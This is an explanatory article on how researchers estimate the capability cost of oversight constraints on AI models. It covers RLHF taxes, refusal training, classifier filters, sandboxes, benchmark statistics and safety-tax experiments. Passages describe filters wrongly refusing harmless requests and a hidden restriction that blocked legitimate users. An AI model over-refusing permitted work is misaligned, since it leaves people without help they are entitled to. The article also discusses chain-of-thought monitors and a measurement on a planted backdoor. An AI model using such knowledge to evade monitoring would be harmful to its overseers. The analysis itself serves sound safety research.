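# Measuring the capability cost of constraints imposed on AI systems for oversight

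## Oversight constraints and the kinds of cost they can carry

An oversight constraint is a limit that a developer places on how an AI model trains, reasons, answers or acts, so that people or other programs can check the model and stop it. Examples include a reward for reasoning in one readable language, a filter that blocks certain answers, and a sealed-off computer in which the model has to work. These constraints can make a model less accurate, slower or more expensive to run. The capability cost of a constraint is how much worse a system performs with it than without it. Reported losses range from severe to none, and a few studies have found gains.

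### Building and scoring a language model

Most of the research concerns language models, which developers make in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, describes the pretraining stage. A model works through billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of its internal connections) when it makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has learned a great deal but does not reliably follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, the model produced three more writing assignments.

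Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers that people have written. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes the highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from human preferences. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, had them rank answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as the reward. For mathematics and code, the reward can come from an automatic check. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes checking the model's final answers to mathematics problems against the known ones and running the model's programs on test cases.

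Reasoning models, which developers train largely in this way, write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought, and on hard problems it is part of how the model reaches its answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the structure of the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models. While a transformer produces each piece of text, information passes only from its earlier layers to its later ones. To carry a result from a late layer back to an early one, the model has to write it down and read it again. A long enough series of steps that depend on each other must therefore pass through the text, where a person or a program can read it, although other relevant reasoning may never appear there.

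An agent is a model plus software that gives it tools, such as a web browser, memory or control of a computer, and lets it plan and act over many steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. Some oversight constraints change the model and others change only the software around it.

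A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, and a score is usually the percentage that the model gets right. One common benchmark is AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are single numbers. During training, one DeepSeek model's score on the 2024 problems rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when the company sampled several answers to each problem and took the most common. Because scores depend on the procedure as well as the model, a comparison with and without a constraint is fair only if the procedure stays the same. Scores also tend to overstate how well models perform in practice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between tests and real work, which arises partly because some models have seen the test questions in training. A two-point drop on a benchmark therefore does not necessarily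 make the model two per cent less useful to the people who use it.

### Where constraints act

Many constraints act on training. A developer can reward solutions that are easy to check, train a model to refuse harmful requests, or decline to use a design whose workings nobody can read. Korbak and colleagues raise the last option for architectures that reason in internal numbers instead of words. They also suggest that a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if further training has made its reasoning harder to monitor. In both cases the developer gives up the extra ability of a model it did not build or release, and no test of the released model will reveal that loss.

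Constraints on reasoning apply to the chain of thought, though developers often impose them through training. DeepSeek's first reasoning model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. When training the next one, the company added a language consistency reward equal to the proportion of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. This was added to the reward for the answer.

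DeepSeek said it used the reward for readability, which people preferred, and accepted a slight loss of performance in return. *DeepSeek-R1* does not present the reward as a safety measure, but the reward also helps programs that check the chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour. Developers often have mixed motives for these constraints. Isolating an agent, for instance, contains deliberate misbehaviour and also limits the damage from an ordinary bug. If a developer would want a constraint anyway, attributing its whole cost to oversight overstates the cost of oversight.

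Filters act on requests and answers. Anthropic's post on the biology safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, describes its classifiers as smaller AI systems that detect when someone requests a restricted biology task or when the model produces a harmful output. Such a filter can block a request or pass it to a weaker model. If it blocks a harmless request, the result is a false refusal.

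Finally, a developer can constrain an agent's surroundings by confining it to a sandbox (an isolated environment with limited access to other machines), requiring a person's approval for certain actions, or withholding a tool. Neither a sandbox nor a filter changes the model's weights, so removing either one immediately restores the ability it restricted, whereas a model that has lost an ability in training needs more training to regain it.

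### Leike's three taxes

An "alignment tax" is any extra cost of making a model safer, whether in performance, money or time. Jan Leike, then a leader of OpenAI's alignment team, divided it into three types in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, a blog post that was circulating by January 2023.

A performance tax is a loss on a particular capability. If the unaligned model reaches performance Z on capability X, and the more aligned model reaches something lower, there is a performance tax on X. One model can therefore pay a tax on translation and none on programming. Leike's examples include DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which came out with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. For those purposes the product was worse, however good the pictures it did produce. (Leike would rather express such losses as the extra computation that makes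 up for them.)

Development taxes are the effort and money spent on alignment, including researchers' time, software, computing and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess was that InstructGPT, the instruction-following version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues built, cost 5 to 20 per cent as much to develop as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues report that the final reinforcement learning of their largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days, a unit of computing work, against 3,640 for training GPT-3, which is under 2 per cent. If both percentages are about right, most of the tax went on people, software and experiments. Leike adds that this kind of cost hardly depends on the size of the model, so it is a smaller share of the cost of a bigger project.

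A time-to-deployment tax is the delay between having a pretrained model and having one that is fit to release. OpenAI had to collect prompts and demonstrations, fine-tune, collect comparisons, train the reward model, run the reinforcement learning and have people evaluate the result, mostly one step after another. This took about nine months for GPT-3 but only about three by the time of the post, because the team could reuse data and code. Leike doubted that the shorter delay would last, because at some point more capable models would need different techniques and new infrastructure.

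A constraint can have a low cost of one kind and a high cost of another. Withholding a tool from an agent takes almost no development work or time, but it may rule out whole classes of task. A careful training method could preserve every benchmark score and still delay a release for months.

### Who pays

The capability cost of a constraint is also different from the cost of running the monitor it serves. Korbak and colleagues define a chain-of-thought monitor as an automated system that reads a model's chain of thought, along with other relevant information, and flags suspicious interactions for the developer to block or review. The developer must pay for the computation the monitor uses on every case and for human reviewers' salaries, even if keeping the reasoning readable doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. Conversely, a model that training for readability has made less accurate stays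 less accurate even if nobody runs a monitor. A filter has both kinds of cost because it uses computation to screen each request, which is its inference overhead, and also produces false refusals.

Developers pay for the training, the monitors and the delay, and may recover some of that money through their prices. Ordinary users usually each lose a little accuracy or speed. Specialists can lose much more, but this is hard to see in an average over all users. Suppose that one harmless request in a hundred concerns biology and that a filter wrongly declines half of those. The filter then declines only 0.5 per cent of all harmless requests, but it declines half of a biologist's harmless requests about biology.

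Anthropic expected Fable 5's biology filter to produce many false positives, blocking legitimate users' requests and sending them to a less capable model. The company went ahead because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, and because the filter allowed it to offer the model to everyone else. Anthropic also restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models in a way that users could not see, then made the restriction visible after complaints. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), while warning that users might run into more false positives as the company refined the classifiers. Hidden restrictions make lost capability especially hard to estimate, because the users affected cannot report it.

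The constraints also made outside testing harder. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not evaluate the model fully, because it refused some test prompts or routed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A benchmark score from such a test may reflect a mixture of Fable 5's answers, Opus 4.8's answers and refusals, which makes it a better measure of what a customer gets than of what Fable 5 can do. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic's terms allowed it to keep prompts and outputs for 30 days.

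### History of the term

Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the phrase to an August 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano meant the gap between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and one that is simply as competent as possible. Yudkowsky had earlier been concerned with time, and the EA Forum's *alignment tax* page lists his February 2017 piece on how much development time aligning an advanced AI would add.

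Measurements followed once there were general-purpose language models to align. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues gave models of many sizes a long prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The prompt tended to lower the small models' scores on language and coding tests but made little or no difference to the large models' scores.

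The following year, Ouyang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning from human feedback had lowered InstructGPT's scores on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation, and on translation from French. They then mixed some of the original pretraining data into the new training. This recovered most of the loss and lifted HellaSwag above GPT-3's level, though the model still trailed GPT-3 on the other three. A stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model worked less well. It is unclear how much customers would have noticed the losses, since classification and question answering made up only about 18 per cent of their use, and open-ended writing and brainstorming about 57 per cent.

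Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) that small models suffered "severe" taxes, while those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (adjustable weights) gained "alignment bonuses". After this training, the larger models did better on tests without worked examples in the prompt and equally well on tests with them. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But size is unlikely to explain all of the difference from the InstructGPT results, since InstructGPT went up to 175 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues also used only one of the four tests on which InstructGPT had lost ground, HellaSwag.

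The alignment tax also depends on how strongly a developer trains a model towards human preferences. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) found that the tax grew as training moved the model closer to those preferences. Of the remedies it compared, averaging the model's weights from before and after that training gave the best compromise between alignment and capability.

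## How a capability cost is estimated

Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3, and Bai and colleagues compared models before and after training on human preferences. Neither comparison quite gives the capability cost of a constraint. Strictly, that cost is the performance of the best system a developer could build without the constraint, minus the performance of the best system the same developer could build with it, at equal computation and equal tuning effort. (Tuning means trying out different settings, such as how fast the weights change in training, and keeping what works.)

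The definition compares the best constrained and unconstrained systems because developers adapt to constraints. A developer who has to release an agent without a web browser will train it to manage without one, so testing an agent that has just lost its browser would overstate the capability cost. Both systems have to use the same amount of computation because reasoning models tend to do better when they write more. A constrained model that has to write twice as much to match the unconstrained one is still less capable. If researchers tune the constrained model for a month and the other for an afternoon, they will underestimate the capability cost.

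On this definition the cost can't fall below zero, since a developer who is free of a constraint can still choose to follow it. If a study finds a gain that isn't due to chance, the unconstrained model was not as capable as it could have been. That is probably true of Bai and colleagues' "alignment bonuses", which suggest that training on human preferences was worth doing for capability alone.

The constraint also has to achieve the same thing in every model being compared. Otherwise, a weak constraint would look better than a strong one because it did less. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, therefore measures the capability a model loses when its developer brings it to a fixed safety target, such as fewer than 10 per cent of attacks succeeding. Published estimates are hard to compare on this basis. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation research, notes that studies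 of the alignment tax measure different aspects of the trade-off, and argues for measuring safety, people's preferences and usefulness together.

### Study designs

Researchers cannot observe the best possible system with or without the constraint, so they compare two systems they have. The design closest to the definition is an ablation, in which they train two models from the same starting point, with the same data and computation, and impose the constraint on only one. The estimate depends heavily on the training settings. If researchers reuse settings that suited unconstrained training, they handicap the constrained model and overstate the capability cost. A team proposing a constraint may understate it by tuning its own method carefully and running the baseline on default settings.

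Training is expensive, so researchers often run ablations on small models, and the result may not hold for large ones. Bai and colleagues would have overstated the capability cost if they had tested only small models. Canale explains how small models can also lead researchers to understate it. If the burden of making a model safe has several parts that grow with model size at different rates, a fast-growing part may be too small to notice in a small model but dominate in a large one. For example, if nine-tenths of a small model's burden grows as the square root of size and one-tenth as size to the power 1.2, the total at first grows roughly as size to the power 0.57. Once the model is a thousand times bigger, the exponent is about 1.15, so the burden is growing faster than the model.

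Canale saw a hint of this in Qwen2.5, a family of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training needed to correct the risky dispositions the models expressed grew as model size to the power 0.48 across the whole range, but the exponent rose towards 1 among the larger models. Canale measured training effort rather than lost capability, but lost capability would scale the same way if it were also a sum of such parts.

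Researchers can also impose the constraint on a finished model at run time, for example by telling it to reason in French or by disconnecting a tool. This takes much less compute than training a model under the constraint, but it tends to overstate the lasting capability cost because the model has had no chance to adapt. An agent that was trained with a search engine may waste many of its steps trying to reach one. The estimate can also be too low if the constraint would have interfered with learning. The model may keep using a good method that it found during free training but might never have found under the constraint. These problems are smaller for filters and sandboxes, since developers add them to finished models anyway.

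Outsiders can rarely train a large model, but they can compare a model before and after safety training if the developer publishes both versions. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as the pretrained model's score on a set of general tests minus the safety-trained model's score. But developers change several things between the two versions. They usually teach the model to follow instructions in the same stage, which can hide a loss. According to Leike, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. Leike adds that this comparison leaves out content restrictions, which may have carried their own tax. In other releases, changes unrelated to safety may have lowered a score, in which case the comparison overstates the capability cost.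 The comparison can also miss losses that the tests don't cover, such as a loss that occurs only in other languages when all the tests are in English.

In a shadow deployment, the company runs a filter on real traffic and records what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. Once someone has judged which of the flagged requests were harmless, the record shows how often the filter would decline harmless requests from real users. This count tends to overstate the damage, because users aren't blocked and so have no reason to rephrase. One conversation about a virus may also produce five recorded blocks, although a working filter would have ended or redirected it after the first. But the count leaves out people who would have given up on the product and the delay that a working filter adds to every answer.

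A randomised test assigns users by chance to the constrained or unconstrained version of a system and compares the outcomes. The groups should then differ only in the constraint, and the result includes the effects of how users respond to it. A week-long test will overstate the cost if users later learn to word their requests so that a filter lets them through, and understate it if dissatisfied customers take months to leave. Users' ratings will also understate a loss of accuracy that users can't detect. A company could hardly leave a random half of its users without a filter on the most dangerous subjects. It can compare a strict filter with a looser one, but that measures only the cost of the extra strictness.

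### From lost points to extra computation

All of these designs give a loss in points or in declined requests, which is hard to compare with a price. Leike proposed converting the loss into extra computation. If the more aligned model needs T per cent more computation at inference (when answering) to get back to the old score, it has a T per cent tax. If a developer always has to run the model twice and keep the better answer, the tax is 100 per cent. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also gives a case in which a tenth of tasks need four attempts, and puts the tax at 40 per cent. That figure counts all four attempts, but the model would have made one of them anyway, so the extra computation is 30 per cent.

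Suppose that a constraint lowers a model's score from 80 to 60 per cent, and that the developer lets the constrained model try each problem twice. If the tries are independent, both fail with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so at least one is right in 1 − 0.4² = 84 per cent of cases. If the developer can always tell which answer is right, two tries are enough to regain the old score, and the tax is 100 per cent. (With a perfect check after the first try, the model would need a second try only on the 40 per cent of problems it had got wrong, and the tax would be 40 per cent.)

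Tries are rarely independent in this sense, because some problems are harder than others. In the extreme case, the model always solves 60 per cent of the problems and never solves the rest, so more tries don't help. Real benchmarks fall between this extreme and full independence. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that a model's chances of answering individual questions correctly consistently follow a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p, where p is the model's average accuracy. Under this distribution, the model gets most questions either almost always right or almost always wrong. If its average accuracy is 60 per cent, two tries solve only 72 per cent of the problems and it takes four to reach 81 per cent, which raises the tax from 100 to 300 per cent.

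Selecting the right answer from several tries is also imperfect. With two independent tries at 60 per cent, both are right 36 per cent of the time and exactly one is right 48 per cent of the time. A judge that picks the right answer in three-quarters of the split cases raises the score to 72 per cent, while a judge that guesses leaves it at 60. To reach 80 per cent, the judge must be right in about 92 per cent of the split cases. A majority vote needs no judge but many more tries. If each problem had only two possible answers, going from 60 to 80 per cent by majority vote would take 17 independent tries, a tax of 1,600 per cent.

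Extra computation can't make up for some losses. For example, an agent without access to a company's database can't recover the figures in it by thinking longer. Where extra computation can make up for a loss, the percentage needed applies only to one capability and one target score, and a developer would get a different percentage on another benchmark.

### From computation to time

Computation for a given result keeps getting cheaper, so an overhead can be expressed as a delay. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated the trend for the research group Epoch AI by looking for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question.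 Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. Across the benchmarks, the cost of a given score fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

If a constraint multiplies the cost of a score by 1 + T, and time divides that cost by 13 every year, then the constrained system becomes as cheap as the unconstrained one is today after

months = 12 × ln(1 + T) / ln 13

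where T is a fraction and ln is the natural logarithm. An overhead of 23.7 per cent, the figure Anthropic gave for an early version of its filters, comes to about one month. A doubling of cost comes to just over three months, and the 300 per cent tax in the example above to six and a half. The delay doesn't go away when the months have passed, because the unconstrained system has become cheaper in the meantime. The constrained developer stays the same distance behind.

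The formula assumes that the overhead remains the same percentage as models change, that the constrained system benefits from the trend as much as any other, and that extra computation can make up for the loss. It also assumes that 13-fold is the right rate for the task. Roodman and Bye found slower falls for games (7- to 10-fold a year) and faster ones for mathematics (16- to 19-fold). The cost of a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competition drives the price down. In that case, part of the fall comes from lower profit margins rather than less computation. Roodman and Bye warn against treating their numbers as exact.

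Other researchers estimate that prices fall more slowly. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the decline at 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites work in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on the mathematics test MATH 500 and 3.2-fold on AIME 2024. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models and adjusted them for the models' quality. The adjusted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half.

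| Rate at which costs fall | Delay from a 23.7% overhead | Delay from a doubling of cost |
|---|---|---|
| 75-fold a year (Roodman and Bye, newly reached scores) | 0.6 months | 1.9 months |
| 13-fold (Roodman and Bye, average) | 1.0 months | 3.2 months |
| 5- to 10-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 1.1 to 1.6 months | 3.6 to 5.2 months |
| 4.7-fold (Roodman and Bye, two years on) | 1.6 months | 5.4 months |
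| About 2-fold (Zhu) | 3.5 months | 11.4 months |

The top and bottom rows differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Roodman and Bye tracked the cheapest model that could reach a given score, while Zhu tracked prices across the market. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because the amount of text reasoning models used per task grew faster than the price of text fell. If that is the relevant price, a constrained developer would never catch up with today's cost, and the formula has no solution. For a developer who can switch freely to the cheapest model, 13-fold seems a fair central figure, but "about a month" could easily be two weeks or three months.

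### How many questions a test needs

Reported losses are often only a point or two, and chance alone can produce differences of that size. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from all the questions that someone might have asked, and gives a formula for how many a study needs. For the usual standards, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real loss (its "power"), it comes to

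questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / loss²

The variance measures how much the difference between the two models' results varies from question to question. If each model is right half the time, the variance of its results is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two models answer separate sets of questions, their variances add up to 0.5. Each model then has to answer about 39,000 questions to detect a loss of one percentage point (0.01).

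Using the same questions for both models greatly reduces the noise, because only questions on which their results differ add to it. If 10 per cent of results differ, the variance is about 0.1 and the study needs about 7,800 questions. That share is optimistic, because Wang compared many pairs of models with similar scores and found that the variance was usually close to that of a single model. At 50 per cent accuracy that is 0.25, which means that about a quarter of results differed, and the study would need about 19,600 questions. Two versions of one model may differ less, but language models choose their words partly at random. Under Wang's beta distribution, even a single model answering every question twice would get a different result on a quarter of them.

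Averaging several answers to each question reduces the number of questions needed. Wang analysed one pair of training runs that started from the same model and were tested on 500 real software problems. In that comparison, random variation in answers caused about six times as much error as the choice of questions, so averaging 36 answers per question would cut the total error to about a quarter. If the same ratio held for the benchmark above, about 1,100 questions would be enough instead of 19,600. Each model would still have to produce about 38,000 answers, so fewer questions would have to be written, but the amount of computation would not fall.

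AIME has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points and a single run can't show a one-point loss. By Miller's formula, if two models each answer about half the problems correctly, a study that gives them different problems can reliably detect a difference only if it is at least roughly 36 points. If both models get the same problems and their results differ on 10 per cent of them, the threshold is 16 points. Repeated runs reduce the error from randomness in the models' answers, but 30 problems are still a small sample of mathematics.

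A large benchmark can also give a less precise estimate than its number of questions suggests. DROP, one of the reading tests on which InstructGPT's scores fell, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several questions wrong. When Miller allowed for this, the margin of error was three times as large. A study would need about nine times as many such questions to make up for the difference. Mistakes of this kind seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small.

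### Luck in training, and claims of no loss

Testing models on more questions does not reduce the random variation that comes from training. Each training run uses a random seed, a number that determines things like the order of the training examples, and two runs that differ only in their seeds produce somewhat different models. Wang checked whether such pairs differed more often than the choice of questions would explain. They did on one question-answering benchmark, but on HellaSwag they differed less often than expected. A study that trains one model with a constraint and one without may therefore find a highly significant difference that the constraint did not cause.

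To rule out chance differences between training runs, researchers have to train several models with the constraint and several without. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, detecting a one-point loss takes about 16 runs of each kind. That is feasible for a small model, but a developer is unlikely to train its largest model 32 times. This is one reason the best-controlled estimates tend to come from small models that are not used in practice.

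Claims that a constraint does not reduce capability need particular care, because a 30-problem test that finds "no significant loss" is compatible with a loss of ten points. It is better to decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say one point, and then show that the whole margin of error lies within that bound. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses this procedure and a null test, in which the researchers compare two samples from the same model, so any difference is a false alarm. The method comes from an earlier study by Kaplan, which also included changes known to have an effect, to check whether the test could detect real effects.

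The risk of a false alarm also grows with the number of benchmarks. If a constraint has no effect and a team tests it on 20 independent benchmarks at the 5 per cent significance level, the chance of at least one significant change is 64 per cent. Correcting for multiple comparisons can remove many apparent differences. *evalci* (2026), which presents a statistics program for evaluations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction.

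### Saturated benchmarks and worst cases

Benchmarks on which models already score near the maximum tend to underestimate a capability loss. If the unconstrained model could solve problems far harder than any on the test, a constraint may remove much of that ability and still leave the score at 98 per cent. Benchmarks now reach this point quickly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes tests that their makers expected to last for years but that models saturated within months. A test that is far too hard also hides losses, because the model fails nearly every problem with or without the constraint.

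A model that has seen the questions in training can also produce the answers from memory, with or without the constraint. In Zhu's work on prices, leaving out benchmarks with signs of such contamination hardly changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it changed the estimated fall in prices by 0.49 log points a year, against a headline figure of 0.73. A capability cost is the size of a difference, so a stable ranking is not enough to justify using a doubtful benchmark to estimate it, though developers sometimes defend such benchmarks on that ground.

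Average scores also hide inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, the same five averaged 85.8 per cent, and the weakest of the 18 models scored far lower.

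A constraint that slightly lowers a model's average accuracy can reduce its reliability by more. If errors are independent, a model that is right 98 per cent of the time gets four answers in a row right 92.2 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent accuracy, this falls to 88.5 per cent, so a loss of one percentage point becomes a loss of nearly four. In practice, errors cluster on particular questions, and the effect may be weaker or stronger depending on where the constraint adds new errors. A company that uses a model to process invoices without supervision would care more about the loss of reliability than the loss of average accuracy.

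Kelly and colleagues compared different models, not constrained and unconstrained versions of one model, so their results don't give the capability cost of any constraint. They also kept only starting questions that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, which makes models look less reliable than they would be on ordinary easy questions. Their method could still be used to compare constrained and unconstrained versions of a model. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) offers another method that could, which arranges revised benchmarks by difficulty and looks for the hardest one on which a model makes no mistakes. A constraint that moved a model down that scale would have a capability cost even if the model's average on hard problems stayed the same. Extra computation may not recover such losses. On Humanity's First Exam, 73 per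 cent of the wrong answers involved seeing what was in a picture, and longer reasoning helped far less with that than with text.

### Who reports the estimate

A team that can choose its benchmarks, model sizes and statistical test after seeing the results can usually find a combination that gives a low capability cost, or a high one. Preregistration limits this freedom because researchers publish their plan, including what would count as a finding, before they collect the data. Canale preregistered the Qwen2.5 tests and therefore had to report two of the four measurements, those on flattery and a planted backdoor, as undetermined. Under a looser plan, it would have been tempting to present the flattery estimate, an exponent of 0.89, as good news about large models.

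Most people who report capability costs have an interest in the result. A company that sells a filter benefits from a low figure, while a company resisting a rule benefits from a high one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* proposes a way to reduce the alignment tax, which looks more useful if the tax is large without it. These interests don't make a figure wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to results that were unwelcome to the people who published them, such as the losses that Ouyang and colleagues and DeepSeek reported for their own methods. Similarly, Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that no Google model came first on the exam from Kelly and colleagues, who work for Google.

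Independent researchers can repeat a benchmark test on any model they can access, and they can repeat an ablation on a small open model. For the largest commercial models, only the developer has the unconstrained version, the training data and the computers to train a matched baseline. The developer is therefore often the only one that can estimate the cost properly, and it also has the most at stake in the result.

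## Safety training and lost reasoning ability

Refusal training, which teaches models to decline harmful requests, is the oversight constraint whose resulting capability loss researchers have studied longest. It limits what a model does without making the model easier to inspect, and one kind cuts the chain of thought on harmful requests to a single sentence. Findings on it still matter for other constraints, because developers often impose those the same way, by training a model further after it has learned to reason.

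The loss is usually called the safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a training method, defines it as the drop in reasoning performance from the model before safety training, or zero if there is no drop. Counting gains as zero biases the average tax upwards. If safety training had no effect and scores changed only by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the average tax would be 0.4 points.

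### The Safety Tax experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) took three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters (s1.1-32B, LIMO32B and a DeepSeek model) and trained each on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals, going through the set five times. All three came from the same general model, Qwen-32B-Instruct, and differed in the reasoning training their developers had added.

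They did this with two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built themselves, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!", and a polite refusal follows. In SafeChain, an existing dataset from which they took a sample, the model reasons at length about the request before it refuses. To measure harmfulness, they put 1,000 new harmful questions to each model and had another model judge the answers. The full results for s1.1-32B, in per cent, were:

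| Model | Harmful answers | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH 500 | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 |
| After reasoning training | 60.4 | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 |
| With DirectRefusal added | 0.8 | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| With SafeChain added | 30.8 | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 |

DirectRefusal training almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points. Reasoning training had added only 22.6 points, so the model scored lower on these tests than it had before that training. The refusal training took ten minutes on eight chips, so the development tax was small despite the large performance tax. SafeChain training lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers nearly twice as often as the original Qwen model.

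For the other two models, Huang and colleagues report accuracy only on GPQA. DirectRefusal lowered each model's accuracy by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's accuracy by one point, or two questions out of 198, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. LIMO32B lost 8 points with SafeChain and became no safer (29.5 per cent of its answers were harmful before and 30.5 per cent after), so a trade-off between safety and reasoning can't explain its loss.

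This design is close to an ablation, because nothing else changed between the two measurements. But the training data contained no harmless requests or ordinary reasoning problems. A developer would normally mix some in, as OpenAI mixed pretraining data into InstructGPT's training. DirectRefusal trained the model on 1,000 examples in which the correct response was to stop thinking after one sentence. Huang and colleagues did not train a control model to give equally brief answers to harmless questions, so their experiment cannot separate the reasoning ability lost by learning to refuse from that lost by learning to think less.

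### How much the form of the data matters

Huang and colleagues suspected that the DeepSeek model lost so little reasoning ability because SafeChain's text came from another DeepSeek model and resembled its own. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training a model on a refusal dataset, they asked that model to rewrite the dataset's reasoning and refusals in its own words. They kept the original wherever the rewrite was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it. The harmful requests and the decision to refuse them stayed the same.

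Training s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on the original DirectRefusal data reduced its average accuracy on four tests from 57.8 to 18.5 per cent. The reworded data reduced it only to 48.7 per cent, so about three-quarters of the loss came from the form of the data. Safe answers rose from 38.3 to 96.3 per cent with the reworded data and to 99.5 per cent with the original. On s1.1-32B, rewording avoided about three-fifths of the accuracy loss. With a third dataset, STAR-1, it avoided only 3.4 of the 17.1 points lost. Rewording probably also lengthened DirectRefusal's one-sentence reasoning, and if so, length may matter as much as style.

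The exact sizes of these losses are uncertain. Both studies trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same settings. The trained model scored about 35 per cent on GPQA in both studies, but on MATH 500 it scored 48.8 per cent in one and 74.4 per cent in the other. Xie and colleagues also limited each answer, including its reasoning, to 5,000 tokens (word fragments). This may be why s1.1-7B scored only 28.7 per cent on one broad test of knowledge, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. If the limit lowered the baseline, it would make the loss look smaller than it is.

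How much reasoning ability a model loses also depends on how the developer updates its weights. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, found that ordinary training on DirectRefusal changes a model's weights in roughly 40 to 100 independent directions in most layers. They used the same data with LoRA, a technique that needs fewer computing resources and limits the change to very few directions (in their main experiments, one for each block of weights). Models with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters became about as safe as with ordinary training and reasoned nearly as well as before, with slight losses on some coding and mathematics tests.

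Xie and colleagues could not get this result with DirectRefusal's original wording. Training on it with a variant of LoRA made the model no safer, perhaps because they trained it more gently. With the reworded data, the same variant raised safe answers from 38.3 to 98.7 per cent, and average accuracy was 59.2 per cent, slightly above its starting level. For this model and these four tests, this combination of data and method left no measurable safety tax.

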